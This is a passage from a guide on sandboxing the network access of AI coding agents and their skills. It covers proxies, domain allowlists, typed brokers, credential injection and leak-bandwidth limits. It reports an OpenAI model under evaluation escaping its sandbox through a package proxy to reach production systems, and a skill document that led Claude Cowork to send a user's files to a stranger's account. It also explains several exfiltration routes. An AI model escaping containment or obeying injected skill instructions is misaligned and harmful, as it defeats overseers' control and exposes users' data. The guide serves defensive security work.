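5. The proxy forwards the request. For a hostname on neither list, it refuses the connection or waits for a decision, usually from the user.

Programs read the proxy's address from the environment variables, but a hostile script can ignore them, so the operating system has to remove every other route to the network. On Linux, the script runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections with no link to the outside. That also cuts the script off from the proxy, so Anthropic connects the two with a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same computer.

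*Aegis OS* (2026) describes this link in more detail for another coding-agent sandbox. A small program inside the sandbox listens where the script expects the proxy and forwards everything through the socket. Each connection must also present a random token, so that one agent's sandbox can't use another's permissions. On macOS, the same system uses a Seatbelt profile that denies all outgoing connections except those to the port where the proxy listens.

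In Claude Code, a user sets this up for the converter by allowing the exchange-rate server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. An entry without a port allows every port on that server. The user should also turn on `strictAllowlist` in their personal settings, since Claude Code ignores it in a project's files. Without this setting, the user may get a prompt for each new server, and in the mode that skips permission checks, scripts can connect to any server the user hasn't explicitly denied.

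The agent's web-fetching tool still needs its own permission rule. According to Anthropic, a rule that lets the tool fetch from a domain also lets sandboxed scripts reach that domain.

The restriction is worth testing by asking Claude to fetch a page from a server that isn't on the list. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that early versions of Anthropic's sandbox runtime failed to enforce the network limit when the user had allowed no domains, the strictest setting. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

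### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

A script that can read login keys and contact any server can steal the keys, even if it can't change any files. If a script can write files anywhere, it can get around a network limit, for example by changing a settings or startup file that a program outside the sandbox later uses.

Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits and keep the network allowlist. Anthropic advises this only when the user trusts the work not to extend its own access. A project's settings can't switch off the file limits, so a downloaded repository can't disable them for the user.

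Unix sockets fall between file system and network limits, because they appear in the file system but can give a skill access to services that have their own network connection. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional filter to block them, which is worth installing for anyone who runs unfamiliar skills there.

### From no network to a single typed request

Network controls range from blocking every connection to providing a broker, a trusted program outside the sandbox that performs one operation for the script. A typed broker accepts only values of a fixed kind, such as two currency codes.

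| Control | What the converter's script could send | What someone has to provide |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No network | Nothing | The exchange rate, supplied some other way |
| Domain allowlist | Any request to the exchange-rate server | A list of hostnames |
| Rules on method and path | Any request that fits the rules | A rule for each kind of request, and a proxy that can decrypt traffic |
| Typed broker | Two currency codes | A small program for each service |

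Running without a network is the best default for a skill that doesn't need one. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outbound access by default, according to its *Shell* documentation. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on company servers, likewise gives code sandboxes no external access in most cases. If a task needs the internet, the design calls for a proxy that inspects traffic and an approval step.

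Domain allowlists are easy to understand and suit many skills. They should contain hostnames because a service's IP addresses change. OpenAI's hosted containers have two allowlists, one for the organisation and one for each request, and a request fails if it names a domain outside the organisation's list. In the OpenAI guide *Shell + Skills + Compaction*, Guo (2026) warns that combining skills with open network access creates a high-risk path for data theft, and recommends keeping the organisation's list small and each job's list even smaller.

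Filtering by hostname doesn't limit what a request can do once the host is allowed. simedw (2026), a developer who describes building a proxy, points out that a firewall rule for Anthropic's API allows every operation there with any credential. A proxy that inspects web traffic can distinguish a download from an upload, or one repository from another. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI models, has ordered rules on host, path and method, and refuses any request that no rule allows.

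To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it and encrypt it again. The sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can then read everything that passes through it, including passwords. Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the hostname the script supplies. Anthropic warns that a script may be able to misstate the hostname and reach a server that isn't on the list. A user who needs a firmer guarantee has to supply a proxy that inspects the traffic.

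Restricting HTTP methods gives only partial protection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option in Codex's cloud service that allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to retrieve information. The option blocks ordinary uploads and many changes to online accounts. But the address in a GET request can contain data, so a script could still send information to the server it contacts.

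### When a permitted domain hosts other people's accounts

If an allowlist includes a domain that holds data for many customers, a script may be able to send files to a stranger's account there without contacting any forbidden server. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a domain broad enough to create this risk.

Researchers have demonstrated the problem in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic desktop agent for general office work that was already in use. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that was allowed to reach Anthropic's API, which the product needs. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which Willison (2026) reported on 14 January, showed that a document presented as a skill could cause Cowork to send files from the user's folder to another person's Anthropic account. Anthropic later confirmed the case, and neither company reported any victims.

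The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now describes an entry as a "capability grant", because each entry permits everything a script can do through that domain. Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a proxy that passes requests to its API only if they carry the session's token, so uploads can go only to the user's account. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic can't distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests once they reach its servers.

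Shared domains can also supply unwanted content, because an allowlist of package registries limits where code comes from but not who wrote it. The training environments in *Avalon-M1* included programming tasks based on public repositories. A permitted server for Go packages also offered later versions of those repositories, which may well have contained the solutions.

Before allowing a domain, a user should ask whether a stranger could open an account there, publish content there, or read what others send. A central bank's page of exchange rates raises none of these concerns. For a code-hosting site, allowing downloads from only one repository is much safer than allowing the whole domain.

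### How much data one request can carry

A typed broker suits the currency converter well. The script passes the broker two currency codes, such as EUR and JPY. The broker checks that both are on its list of 170 currencies and that they differ, then builds the request itself. It checks that the reply is a plausible number and returns only that number. The amount the user wants to convert never leaves the computer, because the script does the multiplication.

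This design puts a limit on what a malicious script could reveal. There are 170 choices for the first code and 169 for the second, so the most that one request can convey is

log₂(170 × 169) = log₂(28,730) ≈ 14.8 bits.

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Suppose the script could instead write its own web address of 2,000 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols. Each character could then carry log₂(64) = 6 bits, for a total of

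2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits.

That is about 810 times as much, enough for 46 secret 256-bit keys. With the broker, one such key would need at least 18 requests.

Together, *n* requests can reveal up to 14.8*n* bits, so a broker with no limit on requests would only delay a theft, perhaps by a few seconds. With a limit of five requests a day, at most 74 bits could leak each day, and stealing a 256-bit key would take at least four days. The limit has to apply across sessions, or restarting the agent would reset it. Few people convert currencies more than five times a day, but someone who does would need a higher limit, which would allow a faster leak.

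These figures are upper bounds on the content of the requests and exclude anything a script could convey through the timing of its requests. The requests go only to the exchange-rate server, so a thief would have to run that server or be able to see its traffic to receive the data.

Scanning free-form requests for secrets is a weaker alternative. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out that such scanners look for known secrets in a message but don't check whether harmless-looking text conceals one. Lan and colleagues found that spreading a leak over several requests reduced the amount visible in any single request by 73%. A proxy should therefore keep a running total for each destination as well as check each request.

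A trusted program that downloads the full table of 170 rates every morning is even safer for the converter than a broker that takes two codes, because its request is always the same and reveals nothing about the user's files. The script can then read the table from disk without network access. This wouldn't work for a web-search skill, because there is no small, fixed set of results to download in advance.

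### Installing packages before going offline

Many skills need the internet only to install packages, so they can do that first and then run offline. Codex's cloud service runs setup scripts with internet access, then starts the agent offline unless the user has enabled access. The system in *Avalon-M1* can also switch a sandbox to a stricter network policy before the agent's first command. It waits until the new policy is in force, so the agent never runs under the earlier, looser policy.

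Taking the sandbox offline limits the damage from a malicious package that passes every earlier check. The poisoned Microsoft packages from November 2026 stole login tokens when Python started. In an offline sandbox, they could have read any tokens left inside but would have had no connection to send them over.

Installation is still risky because some packages run code while they install. OpenAI removes the user's secrets from Codex's cloud service only after setup, the stage with full internet access, so a malicious package that runs during setup could read a secret and send it out. Installing packages without secrets present is safer, as is using a controlled mirror, a server that holds copies of packages the organisation has approved. Hash checks can then confirm that each download matches the lockfile.

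A package mirror can become a way out of the sandbox if it can reach the internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) describes an incident disclosed in July, in which an OpenAI model under internal evaluation escaped its sandbox. The allowlist kept the sandbox off the internet but let it reach a package proxy that had internet access. The model escaped through that proxy and then accessed Hugging Face's production systems.

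GitLab recommends letting a package proxy contact only the registries it serves, and blocking administrative functions that package downloads don't use. It also advises monitoring the proxy for unusual traffic and protecting it as carefully as a server on the open internet. A mirror that only serves files someone has already copied to it is even safer, because it doesn't need an internet connection.

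### Fetching in one process and computing in another

Some skills need fresh data every time they run, so they can't go offline after setup. They can instead divide the work between two processes with different access:

| | Fetching process | Computing process |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Network | The exchange-rate server | None |
| Private files | None | The user's spreadsheet of expenses |
| Output | A table of rates | The total in yen |

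The fetching process saves the rates in a file, which the computing process reads. To steal data, a malicious script would need both private data and a network connection, two elements of the lethal trifecta. The fetching process has no private data, and the computing process, which does, has no network connection.

Data must flow only from the fetching process to the computing process. If both can write to the same folder, the computing process could write private data where the fetching process can read it. The computing process should have read-only access to the rates, and the fetching process should have no access to the results.

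The agent is harder to separate because it usually starts both processes and reads their output. If the spreadsheet contains hidden instructions, the agent might pass private text to the fetching process as part of its next task. The fetching process should take no free text from the agent. It could download all the rates daily, which needs no input, or receive requests through a typed broker that accepts only currency codes. The agent's other tools, such as email and web fetching, need their own limits.

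A research skill can use the same division, even though it has to open pages all over the web. Its fetching process can have broad network access as long as it runs in an environment without the user's documents or passwords. The user loses some convenience, because the skill can't tailor its searches to private files.

### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

If the exchange-rate service requires an access key, the proxy can add the key to requests for approved servers, so the script holds at most a placeholder. Claude Code's mask mode, OpenAI's hosted containers and Docker's sandboxes all work this way. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* describes the same arrangement for code running on its platform.

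In mask mode, the user can name the servers permitted to receive each credential. If the user names none, the proxy adds the credential wherever its placeholder appears in a request to any allowed domain, so a key for the exchange-rate service could reach a different company's server. The user can prevent this by adding one line that names the permitted server.

A proxy that only changes outgoing requests passes the server's reply back unchanged. Some testing services send back the headers they receive, so a real key should never go to one of them.

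A malicious script can still use the key through the proxy, so the key should allow as little as possible. A key that can only read exchange rates and has a low spending limit leaves little to misuse. If the key also gives access to the user's account settings, the proxy should restrict the paths and methods the script can request.

### What strict network rules break

Claude Code's proxy handles programs that read its environment variables, such as curl, npm and Git over HTTPS. Many other programs open their own connections and fail inside the sandbox even if the user has allowed the server. Anthropic lists plain `ssh` and most database drivers among them. Traffic that doesn't use TCP, such as `ping` and some newer web connections, can't leave the sandbox. By default, a script can't connect directly to a database or test server that runs outside the sandbox on the same computer.

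Docker avoids some of these failures with a transparent proxy, which receives a program's traffic even if the program isn't configured to use a proxy. This proxy enforces the same network policy but can't add credentials.

When a program fails in the sandbox, users may exclude it, which removes its file limits as well as its network limits. On a Mac, for example, Git can't connect over SSH from inside Claude Code's sandbox. Switching the repository to HTTPS fixes this and keeps the limits, but excluding Git's network commands lets them contact any server.

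Strict limits can also make agents less successful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks with and without restrictions. Their strictest policy combined a fixed list of network destinations with a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. It lowered every agent's completion rate, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and raised the average cost per task by 16.0% to 167.3%. It also made seven of the tasks impossible by blocking something they required.

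The network list probably wasn't the main cause. Davidovich and colleagues also tested removing administrator rights alone. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 15.3 points from that change and only 2.7 more under the full policy. Grok 4.5 lost 9.0 points and then regained 1.9 under the full policy, a difference small enough to be chance with three runs per task. However, the network list was fairly broad, so the results are weak evidence of how a list with one or two domains would affect scores.

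Clear error messages may reduce the problems these restrictions cause. The agents in this study weren't told about the restrictions and saw only ordinary failures. Runs often continued until they ran out of time or ended with a wrong answer. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* immediately returns an error with the reason for the refusal, so programs don't hang waiting for a reply. Claude Code gives the agent the name of the blocked server, which helps the agent explain the problem to the user, who can decide whether the skill needs that server.

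A proxy can also help the user write the list. *Avalon-M1* describes an audit mode in which the proxy records what a policy would block but lets the traffic through. The user can run a skill this way a few times and then allow only the servers it needed. An unfamiliar skill should run in audit mode only inside a sandbox without private data, because the proxy doesn't block anything in that mode.

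### Broad default allowlists

Companies that make coding agents often supply a list of allowed domains. GitHub's Copilot coding agent has a firewall and a recommended list for downloading packages, both on by default. OpenAI offers a preset called "Common dependencies" for Codex's cloud service, though internet access there is off until the user enables it. In March 2026, new Docker sandboxes allowed all traffic except to blocked addresses, such as those on private networks.

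A ready-made list of allowed domains saves users a lot of work. OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains can take trial and error, and users who get a prompt for every package registry may start approving everything or turn the limits off. Even a broad list blocks most of the internet. The rankaj weather skill sent stolen keys to an outside server, and a default list would have stopped that unless it included the server.

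These lists can include services where strangers can open accounts. OpenAI's preset has 71 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and azure.com. It protects well against a thief who sends data to a server that isn't on the list, but much less against one who knows the list and uses a service on it. The currency converter needs none of the 71 domains once its packages are installed.

A broad list therefore makes more sense as an outer limit for general coding than as the policy for a particular skill. Claude Code's auto mode comes close to setting a narrower policy for each task. Claude names the servers a command needs, a separate model reviews them with the command, and the permission ends when the command finishes. This avoids leaving a domain open for the whole session, but it relies on a model's judgement, and a malicious skill could include a plausible reason for contacting its own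 server. For a skill with one known destination, a fixed list that the user writes is simpler and more dependable.
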